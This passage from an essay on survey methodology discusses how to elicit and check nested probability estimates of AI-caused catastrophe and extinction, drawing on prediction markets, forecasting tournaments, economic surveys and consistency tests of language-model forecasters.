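The AI Impacts question asks about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In its FAQ, Grace explains that she made it broader than extinction to include every scenario that is effectively the end of humanity. She acknowledges that the answers therefore don't show how much probability people put on literal extinction. Respondents' comments suggest that extinction may be a small part of the total.

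An event that includes people losing control of their future can't serve as a severity level above "at least a million deaths", since people could lose control without dying. Using mutually exclusive categories defined by both deaths and loss of control avoids this problem. The figures are invented.

| | Humans stay in control | Humans permanently disempowered |
|---|---|---|
| Under a million deaths | 88% | 4% |
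| At least a million deaths, some survivors | 5% | 2% |
| Extinction | – | 1% |

This respondent gives an 8% chance (5% + 2% + 1%) to at least a million deaths and a 7% chance (4% + 2% + 1%) to extinction or disempowerment. Her answers would be just as consistent if the second figure were larger. Extinction is included in both events, so it can be the most severe level on a scale of deaths or a scale of disempowerment.

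The other AI Impacts question, about "extremely bad" outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)", gives an example but sets no threshold. One researcher may count a war that kills 100 million people, while another may count only extinction. The category should at least include extinction, so the question can be used to check for reversals, but a step ratio calculated from it has no clear meaning.

#### Mismatched questions on a betting site

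Combining questions written at different times into one severity scale can make a worse outcome look more likely than a milder one, even when the forecasts are consistent. Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions, has had markets on whether an AI disaster will kill at least 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people before 2029. It has also had one on whether AI will cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. When a forecaster compared them, the last market stood at 32%, higher than the market on 100,000 deaths. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the last market had a later deadline and also counted damage without a million deaths.

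The market prices seem to imply that a million deaths were more likely than 100,000, but the markets counted different things. The markets on smaller death tolls required the AI itself to act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. The million-death market also counted people using AI as a weapon, could resolve yes on financial damage alone, and ran for a year longer. It could therefore resolve yes when the 100,000 market did not, so the prices don't contradict each other.

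A longer time horizon alone can have the same effect. Another Manifold market, on a million deaths or $1 trillion in damage before 2070, stood at 44%. The harm is at least as bad as in the 32% market and the probability is higher, but the deadline is 40 years later.

The series also had a small but real reversal, with the market for 10,000 deaths at 56% and the market for 1,000 deaths at 55%. The first event implies the second, so it can't be more probable. But fewer than 15 people had traded in each market, and they may not have been the same people, so the prices don't show that any trader was incoherent.

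The 2008 survey also has a pair of this kind. Participants gave extinction through nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance and extinction through all wars a 4% chance. These estimates can be consistent, because a terrorist or a careless inventor could set off such a weapon outside a war, but they would be a reversal if the weapons were used only in wars.

### The answer scale

Even well-worded questions about several levels of severity fail if respondents can't enter the numbers they believe. Suppose someone puts the chance of a million deaths at 0.4%, a billion deaths at 0.1% and extinction at 0.02%, making each outcome four or five times less likely than the one before. If the survey accepts only whole percentages, she will enter 0% three times, or 1% three times if she doesn't want to call any of them impossible. Either way, her answers won't show that she thinks the more severe outcomes are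 less likely. The superforecasters' median estimates for AI catastrophe and extinction by 2100, which were 2.13% and 0.38%, would have become 2% and 0%.

Rounding to whole percentages also makes the ratios imprecise for slightly larger probabilities. A respondent who enters 2% for the lower rung and 1% for the higher one may believe anything from 1.5% to 2.5% for the first and from 0.5% to 1.5% for the second. Her step ratio looks like 0.5 but could be from 0.2 to 1. If she could enter tenths of a percent, answers of 2.0% and 1.0% would put the ratio between 0.46 and 0.54.

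The conditional format partly avoids this problem. The respondent with 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.02% would enter 25% and 20% for the two steps, so only her first answer would need a fine scale. Exclusive categories make the problem worse, because someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance has to enter 0.0001% and then make the other categories add up to 99.9999%.

#### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

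Odds such as "1 in 5,000" let people express small probabilities easily, but switching to them may change the estimates. The 2022 tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in X in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million.

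The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which of them mattered.

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the format or the list of examples was the likelier cause. One expected the format to matter even with few examples, because people usually hear odds in connection with lotteries. To them 0.1% sounds low while 1 in 1,000 sounds high, so they need a much smaller probability to express "extremely unlikely" in odds. Another thought that a list with many rare events would lower answers more than the format would. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the 1 in 10 million listed for a newborn becoming president, as it would be if people had looked for a rare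 event on the list and judged extinction slightly less likely. The commenters proposed testing the two missing combinations, rare events shown as percentages and common events shown as odds. Because the follow-up also came after the original questions, a good test would assign the four versions at random.

An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less than the public, because experts mostly had views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change the views of either side, which suggests that these people had not made up their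 figures on the spot. But the commenter who had raised the issue pointed out that even if the effect were a thousand times weaker for experts than for the public, experts' estimates would still fall by a factor of several hundred.

#### Katja Grace's objections

Grace doubts that the experiment undermines her survey. Besides arguing that nobody would round 0.0001% up to 5%, she says that if 5% really meant less than 1%, the many answers of 10% and 50% would need explaining too, and it would be strange if all of them were confused attempts to write tiny numbers. She adds that the effect is extreme and, as far as she knows, has been seen only once. If it were common and lasting, she would expect people outside surveys to often cut their estimates drastically after coming across more examples of rare events.

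Her argument about rounding is strong if respondents have a small number in mind and the percentage scale distorts it. It is weaker if they have no number in mind until they see the scale. A worried person might then say 50% on one scale and 1 in 100 on the other, while a less worried person might say 5% and 1 in 100,000. The choice of scale would shift the whole distribution, so answers of 10% and 50% would not be evidence against this possibility.

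Grace also argues that even if the effect is real and widespread, the lower answers may not be more reliable. A rough calculation supports this. A 1-in-15-million chance over about 78 years corresponds to an event that happens less than once every billion years. Yet an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs only 66 million years ago, and the estimate is supposed to cover asteroids, nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI together. Probably few of the graduates who gave this answer would defend it after seeing what it implies.

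Grace acknowledges in a footnote that many of the researchers who entered 0% or 1% may have believed the probability was a tiny fraction of a percent. She is right that this doesn't affect a median of 5%, but it would matter a great deal in a survey that asks about several levels of severity, because the estimates for the most severe outcomes depend on those small answers.

The graduates' answers suggest that ratios between probabilities may change less than the probabilities themselves when the response format changes. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause when they used percentages, and 50% when they used odds. Step ratios between levels of severity may not be as stable, which still needs testing, because these are ratios of medians and the two questions are nested by cause.

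## Prompting, requiring or repairing consistent answers

Even with well-worded questions and a fine answer scale, some respondents will still give an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. For example, a respondent might put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 6% within 10 years, 4% within 30 years and 8% within 100. The researcher can build in a hard constraint, so that the software rejects the 4%, use a soft prompt that points out the inconsistency but lets the respondent keep the answer, or accept the answers and correct them afterwards.

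### What each treatment does to the data

Under a hard constraint, a respondent who enters 6% for 10 years and then 4% for the next, longer horizon can't continue. The quickest fix is to change the 4% to 6%, so with 8% for the longest horizon, the file records 6%, 6% and 8%. If the survey had started with the longest horizon, she would have entered 8%, then 4%, and the software would have rejected 6% for 10 years. The quickest fix would then have been to enter 4%, leaving 4%, 4% and 8%. Reversing the question order lowers her 10-year estimate by a third, and neither file shows that she contradicted herself. Such a survey always records zero reversals, and some of its flat answers started as reversals.

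The software could log the entries it refuses. This records the first contradiction, but after one refusal the respondent knows the rule and will check her later answers against her earlier ones. A hard constraint suits a survey that only needs usable curves, for instance as input to a model. It makes no sense in a survey that tests whether people are coherent.

A soft prompt gives the respondent a chance to explain her answers. She may have answered 6%, 4% and 8% because she read each question as covering only the years since the previous horizon. If so, when prompted she would correct her answers to 6%, 10% and 18%, the running totals of the risks she had in mind. An analyst could not have worked this out from the original answers alone. But if the software overwrites those answers, the evidence of the reversal is lost, as it is under a hard constraint, so the survey has to store both sets.

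None of these treatments affects a respondent who says 5%, 5% and 5%, because flat answers obey monotonicity.

### Pooling adjacent violators

The standard correction is pooling adjacent violators. The analyst goes through the answers from the shortest horizon to the longest and, whenever an answer is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. The respondent's 6% and 4% become 5% and 5%, and the 8% stays because it is higher than 5%. If the new average is lower than the value before it or higher than the next answer, she averages all the original answers involved. For example, 6%, 4%, 3% and 8% first become 5%, 5%, 3% and 8%, and then 4.3%, 4.3%, 4.3% and 8%.

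| | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Hard constraint, shortest horizon first | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Hard constraint, longest horizon first | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Soft prompt, if she had misread the questions | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| Pooling | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Pooling finds the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original answers. Grids that vary both severity and horizon need a more general method, because averaging two neighbours in a row can create a reversal in a column. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds the nearest set of answers obeying all the rules at once.

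They also cite proofs that this kind of correction always makes the answers more accurate as a set. In the example, each answer can be scored by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens within the stated period and 0 if it doesn't. If extinction never comes, pooling lowers the respondent's total error from 0.0116 to 0.0114. The total also falls by 0.0002 if extinction comes within 10 years or between years 30 and 100, and by 0.02 if it comes between years 10 and 30. The improvement is certain but usually tiny, and it applies only to the total. If extinction came within 10 years, her original 6% for that period would have been more accurate than the pooled 5%.

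This gain is small, and pooling puts numbers into the data that nobody gave. It also creates flat answers. The pooled 5% and 5% imply no risk between year 10 and year 30, which the respondent never claimed. The invented respondent with nine answers gave extinction probabilities of 1%, 2% and 1%, which pooling turns into 1%, 1.5% and 1.5%. Her reversals fall from 1 in 12 pairs to zero, and her flat pairs rise from 3 in 12 to 4 in 12. Researchers therefore have to count flat answers before they correct anything.

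The result also depends on the scale used for averaging. If someone says 1% for a shorter horizon and 0.01% for a longer one, the ordinary average is about 0.5%. Averaging the logarithms gives 0.1%, which treats the two answers more evenly because each moves by a factor of ten, but the accuracy guarantee applies only to the ordinary average.

### Flat answers in economic surveys

Economists have asked the public for points on a probability curve since the early 1990s, mostly about income and length of life.

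*Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994) describes a telephone survey of 622 Americans. Interviewers first asked for the lowest and highest income the household could possibly have over the next 12 months. Software used these answers to choose four increasing amounts, and the interviewer asked for the percent chance that income would be below each. These questions are nested, because an income below $20,000 is also below $25,000. If a respondent gave a lower chance for a higher amount, the interviewer pointed this out. Dominitz and Manski write that this made every sequence of answers coherent. They don't report how often interviewers had to step in, so it is unclear from the paper how many people would have given inconsistent answers without help.

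Of the 489 people who answered the threshold questions, 52 got past the interviewers with the same probability for all four amounts. Most of them may have had good reason. The 22 who said 100% may have been sure of a very low income, and the 15 who said 0% may have been sure of a high one. But the other 15, or 3% of the 489, repeated a number between 0% and 100%. Someone who says 50% for every amount from $20,000 to $35,000 is giving her income an even chance of being below $20,000 or above $35,000, and no chance of falling in between. Dominitz and Manski dropped all 52 because they couldn't fit a curve to such answers, so their published results describe only people who varied their estimates.

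The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of people nearing retirement, used a similar pair of questions. Interviewers asked people for their chance of living to 75 or more, and then to 85 or more, on a scale from 0 (absolutely no chance) to 10 (absolutely certain). Reaching 85 requires reaching 75, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. *Evaluation of the Subjective Probabilities of Survival* (Hurd and McGarry, 1995) compares the two answers of 7,916 people.

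| Answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Higher for 75 than for 85 | 70.1% |
| The same, both 0 | 6.9% |
| The same, both 5 | 4.7% |
| The same, both 10 | 9.2% |
| The same, some other number | 6.6% |
| Higher for 85 than for 75 (a reversal) | 2.5% |

Flat answers were eleven times as common as reversals. A hard constraint would have changed the answers of one person in forty and accepted those of the more than one in four who gave the same number twice. These flat answers are also much harder to defend than flat answers about AI. A person can believe that AI will destroy humanity either soon or never, but a flat answer here implies that everyone who reaches 75 will reach 85. At 1990 American death rates, only about half do.

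Rounding explains some of the flat answers. Hurd and McGarry point out that a very optimistic person might round a 95% chance up to 10. But 42% of the people who answered 10 for age 75 also answered 10 for age 85, and Hurd and McGarry think it unlikely that so many were that optimistic. Rounding is an even weaker explanation for people who answered 5 for both ages, since someone with a 50% chance of reaching 75 should put the chance of reaching 85 at around 25%.

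Many people who did lower their answer seem to have lowered it too little. The average 55-year-old gave a 66% chance of reaching 75 and a 43% chance of reaching 85. These answers imply that the yearly death rate doubles, from about 2.1% before 75 to 4.3% after it. In the 1990 figures, the rate more than triples, from 2.0% to 6.5%. Elder (2007), in *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study*, also finds that many respondents fail to account for the rise in yearly death rates with age.

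Hurd and McGarry interpret the answers more generously, arguing that people could reasonably expect death rates to keep falling and that the answers fit a forecast for the year 2000 quite well. This explains the levels, which were 70% and 40% in the forecast. But the forecast also has the yearly death rate tripling after 75, so it doesn't explain why the rate implied by respondents' answers only doubled.

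The survey still had some use despite the flat answers. Smokers gave lower chances of survival than people who had never smoked, and people whose parents had lived long gave higher ones. An AI survey could likewise show sensible differences between respondents even if a quarter of them ignored the time horizon.

Neither survey measures the effect of a prompt. Interviewers in one required everyone to give coherent answers, and the data from the other still contain reversals, but the questions and samples differ too much to compare the two. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to show the prompt to a random half of the respondents.

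#### Balls, bins and drawn curves

Graphical formats can rule out reversals without rejecting any answers. Delavande and Rohwedder (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Expectations in Internet Surveys*, asked people about their future Social Security benefits, the American state pension. A random half answered percent-chance questions. The other half distributed 20 balls over seven ranges of benefits, putting more balls in the ranges they thought more likely. The researchers found that the balls' main advantage was that virtually everybody gave usable answers. Adding up the balls from one end gives a curve that can't fall, and a flat stretch appears as an empty range.

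Twenty balls are far too few for estimating extinction risk, though, because each ball is worth 5% and a respondent can't express anything between 0% and 5% for a range. Someone who thinks the risk this century is 1% would need at least a hundred balls, and a thousand to spread that risk sensibly over several periods.

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled what each participant saw, so they knew the right answers. The averages and ranges they calculated from distributions that participants built on screen were more accurate than those that other participants stated directly. This is good evidence that a graphical tool helps people report what they have seen. It is weaker evidence that the tool helps with estimates of extinction risk, where respondents have no observed distribution to reproduce and may be forming their views as they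 draw.

### Scoring a reversal as a bettor's profit

A count of reversals gives a drop from 50% to 48% the same weight as a drop from 8% to 1%. One way to measure the size of reversals is to calculate how much money a bettor could win from the respondent without any risk.

Suppose a respondent puts the chance of extinction at 8% within 20 years and 5% within 100, and is willing to trade at those prices. A bettor sells her a ticket for $8 that pays $100 if extinction comes within 20 years, and buys one from her for $5 that pays $100 if it comes within 100 years. He is now $3 ahead. If extinction comes within 20 years, the two payments cancel out. If it comes after that but within 100 years, he also collects $100. If it doesn't come within 100 years, neither ticket pays. He makes at least $3 in every case, setting aside the difficulty of collecting.

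If she says 5% for both horizons, he breaks even on the sale and the purchase but still collects $100 if extinction comes between years 20 and 100. His profit is not guaranteed, so her flat answer is coherent, though she may not want to bet on it.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed a refined version of this score for AI systems that make forecasts. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a market. A trader can move a price from *p* to *q*, and earns ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. They give a formula for pairs of opposite events, and the same reasoning for a nested pair gives:

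Sure profit = −2 × ln[√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))]

Here *a* is the probability of the contained event and *b* is the probability of the event that contains it. The formula applies only when *a* is higher than *b*, and otherwise the score is zero.

| Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Profit on $100 tickets | Sure profit in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $10 | 0.0102 |
| 53% | 50% | $3 | 0.0009 |
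| 8% | 5% | $3 | 0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.01% | $0.99 | 0.0081 |
| 5% | 5% | $0 | 0 |

The formula gives more weight than the dollar profit to differences between small probabilities, so the fall from 8% to 5% scores four times as high as the fall from 53% to 50%. Its profits are in the same unit for every kind of rule, so a researcher can add up a person's errors on nested questions, opposites and conditional questions.

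Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the score reaches 0.01, which is the score of a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. This cut-off would miss most reversals about extinction. Someone who says 1% within 20 years and 0.01% within 100 would pass despite a hundredfold error. No reversal fails if the higher answer is below about 1%, and a respondent who says 5% for the shorter horizon fails only if they say about 1.6% or less for the longer one. An AI risk survey should report the scores themselves or set a much lower cut-off.

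Unlike a person, a language model can answer questions about both events in separate sessions without remembering the first question. The answers come from the same forecaster, as in a within-subject test, but neither affects the other. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was among the best reasoning models when Paleka and colleagues tested it, failed the nested check on 27% of pairs from prediction websites and 18% of pairs from news stories. It also failed more than half the time when the second question only reworded the first, so many of the nested failures probably reflect generally unstable answers.

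### Are coherent people more accurate?

If coherent people also make better forecasts, a survey could give their answers more weight. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked forecasters extra, logically related questions. They used the answers to correct each person's estimates and to weight people by their coherence. The resulting averages were up to 30% better than a simple average.

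Collins and colleagues reanalysed their data from 58 psychology students, who rated how likely statements were to be true. One set included "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon", the same statement about Buzz Aldrin, and the statement that it was one of the two. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two. Weighting people by the coherence of their answers cut the average error by up to 21.4% compared with weighting everyone equally. It worked better when the related statements came about 60 questions apart than when they came one after another.

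Collins and colleagues explain convincingly why spacing the questions makes coherence a better sign of knowledge. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give 100%, 0% and 100% however far apart the statements are. A student who is guessing can be coherent only by remembering earlier answers, which is easy when the statements are consecutive and very hard when they are 60 questions apart.

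Wang and colleagues (2011) come closer to a test on real forecasts in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. They used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate.

Coherence may not identify people who can estimate extinction risk accurately. Some people knew the answer about Armstrong, and coherence helped identify them. Election forecasters had polls and past elections to use, but nobody knows whether AI will destroy humanity, so consistent answers may show only that a person is careful with numbers. Researchers also couldn't use easier questions to identify reliable people first, because Collins and colleagues found that students' coherence on other topics poorly predicted their accuracy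 on a given topic.

The weights would also distort the result. A common formula is weight = exp(−β × *d*), where *d* is the distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent set of answers, and β sets how quickly the weight falls as *d* increases. These are the weights for four invented respondents.

| Answers for 10, 30 and 100 years | Distance *d* | Weight if β = 10 | Weight if β = 100 |
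|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.8% | 0.0014 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 6%, 4%, 8% | 0.014 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 60%, 40%, 80% | 0.14 | 0.24 | almost 0 |

The person who ignored the horizon gets full weight. The other three made equally large errors relative to their estimates, but the formula gives less weight to those who think the danger is high. If only the second and fourth respondents had taken the survey, the average for 100 years would be 40% with equal weights and 16% with β = 10. The weighting would lower the estimate this much with no evidence that the less worried respondent is the better forecaster.

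In language models too, more consistent forecasts are not always more accurate. Across the systems that Paleka and colleagues tested, more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The correlations on the two sets of questions were 0.51 and 0.21 for the nested check, and 0.92 and 0.71 for a check on conditional probabilities. Part of this relationship arises because better models do better at both. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to be consistent, the forecasts improved on the consistency rules used for the adjustment but did not become reliably more accurate.

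### Asking for the added risk in each period

A survey can avoid reversals by asking for the chance that AI causes extinction in separate periods, such as the next 10 years, between 10 and 30 years from now, and between 30 and 100 years from now. The researcher adds up the answers, so someone who says 2%, 1% and 3% gets a cumulative curve of 2%, 3% and 6%. The curve can't fall because no answer can be negative. This format also suits respondents who would have misread "within 100 years" as only the years after the previous horizon, since each question now covers only those years. As with categories of severity, respondents have to enter 0% for a period to keep the curve flat.

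The drawback is that the total will probably be too high. People may put some probability in every box, as they may with categories of severity, so adding periods would raise the total. David Mandel's finding about kinds of terrorist attack is consistent with this, though he split the event by type, not by time. Randomly varying the number of periods would show how large the effect is.

High estimates can also add up to more than 100%, as when someone enters 40% for each of three periods. The survey can avoid this by asking for the chance of extinction in each period *if* it has not happened earlier. The researcher then multiplies the chances of survival and subtracts the result from 1, so three answers of 40% give 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The two methods hardly differ for small probabilities, since three answers of 2% give 6% by adding and 5.9% by multiplying the chances of survival.

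Respondents could also state the total for 100 years first and then divide it among the periods. This stops extra boxes from raising the total, but as with other two-step questions, respondents may choose the total without considering the 100-year cut-off.

### A recommended procedure

Researchers who want both honest first answers and considered ones should collect them separately. Respondents first type a probability for each horizon, on separate pages. The software accepts anything from 0% to 100%, shows no warnings at this stage, and saves the answers permanently, so any reversals and flat answers stay in the data.

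The software then draws each respondent's answers as a curve over time and asks whether the curve shows what they think. It can also state the yearly risk that the curve implies. Everyone should see their curve, including people whose answers rise smoothly. If only people with incoherent answers saw it, they would take it as a sign that they had made a mistake, and people with flat answers would never have to look at theirs. Respondents can keep their answers, change them, or say that they misread a question. The software should accept a reversal if the respondent wants to keep it.

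A randomly chosen group of respondents should see their answers again as plain numbers, without a curve. Some people will change an answer just because the survey gives them a second chance, and this group's changes show how many.

The researcher then publishes the first and revised answers, with a table showing how respondents changed them. This example table covers 500 invented respondents.

| | Reversed after seeing the curve | Flat after | Rising after | Total at first |
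|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed at first | 4 | 16 | 20 | 40 |
| Flat at first | 0 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Rising at first | 0 | 10 | 250 | 260 |
| Total after | 4 | 146 | 350 | 500 |

With a hard constraint, the researcher would have seen no reversals and couldn't have told the different kinds of flat answer apart, as she can here. The 120 people who kept a flat answer did so after seeing it as a level line. That is better evidence that they expect the danger early than if they had only typed the same number twice, though some may just have wanted to finish. The 80 who changed a flat answer probably hadn't thought about the horizon. The 16 who moved from a reversal to a flat answer may have chosen the easiest way to stop the line falling, so she should be careful about inferring a belief from their answers.

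The first answers should be compared with earlier surveys, whose respondents saw no curve. The revised answers are closer to what people would defend if asked to explain their estimates. If the median for 100 years rises from 5% to 8% after revision, a report should give both figures. The researcher then needs to pool only the answers of the four people who kept a reversal, and only if she needs to fit a curve to them. She should label the pooled numbers as her own and leave them out of every count of flat answers.
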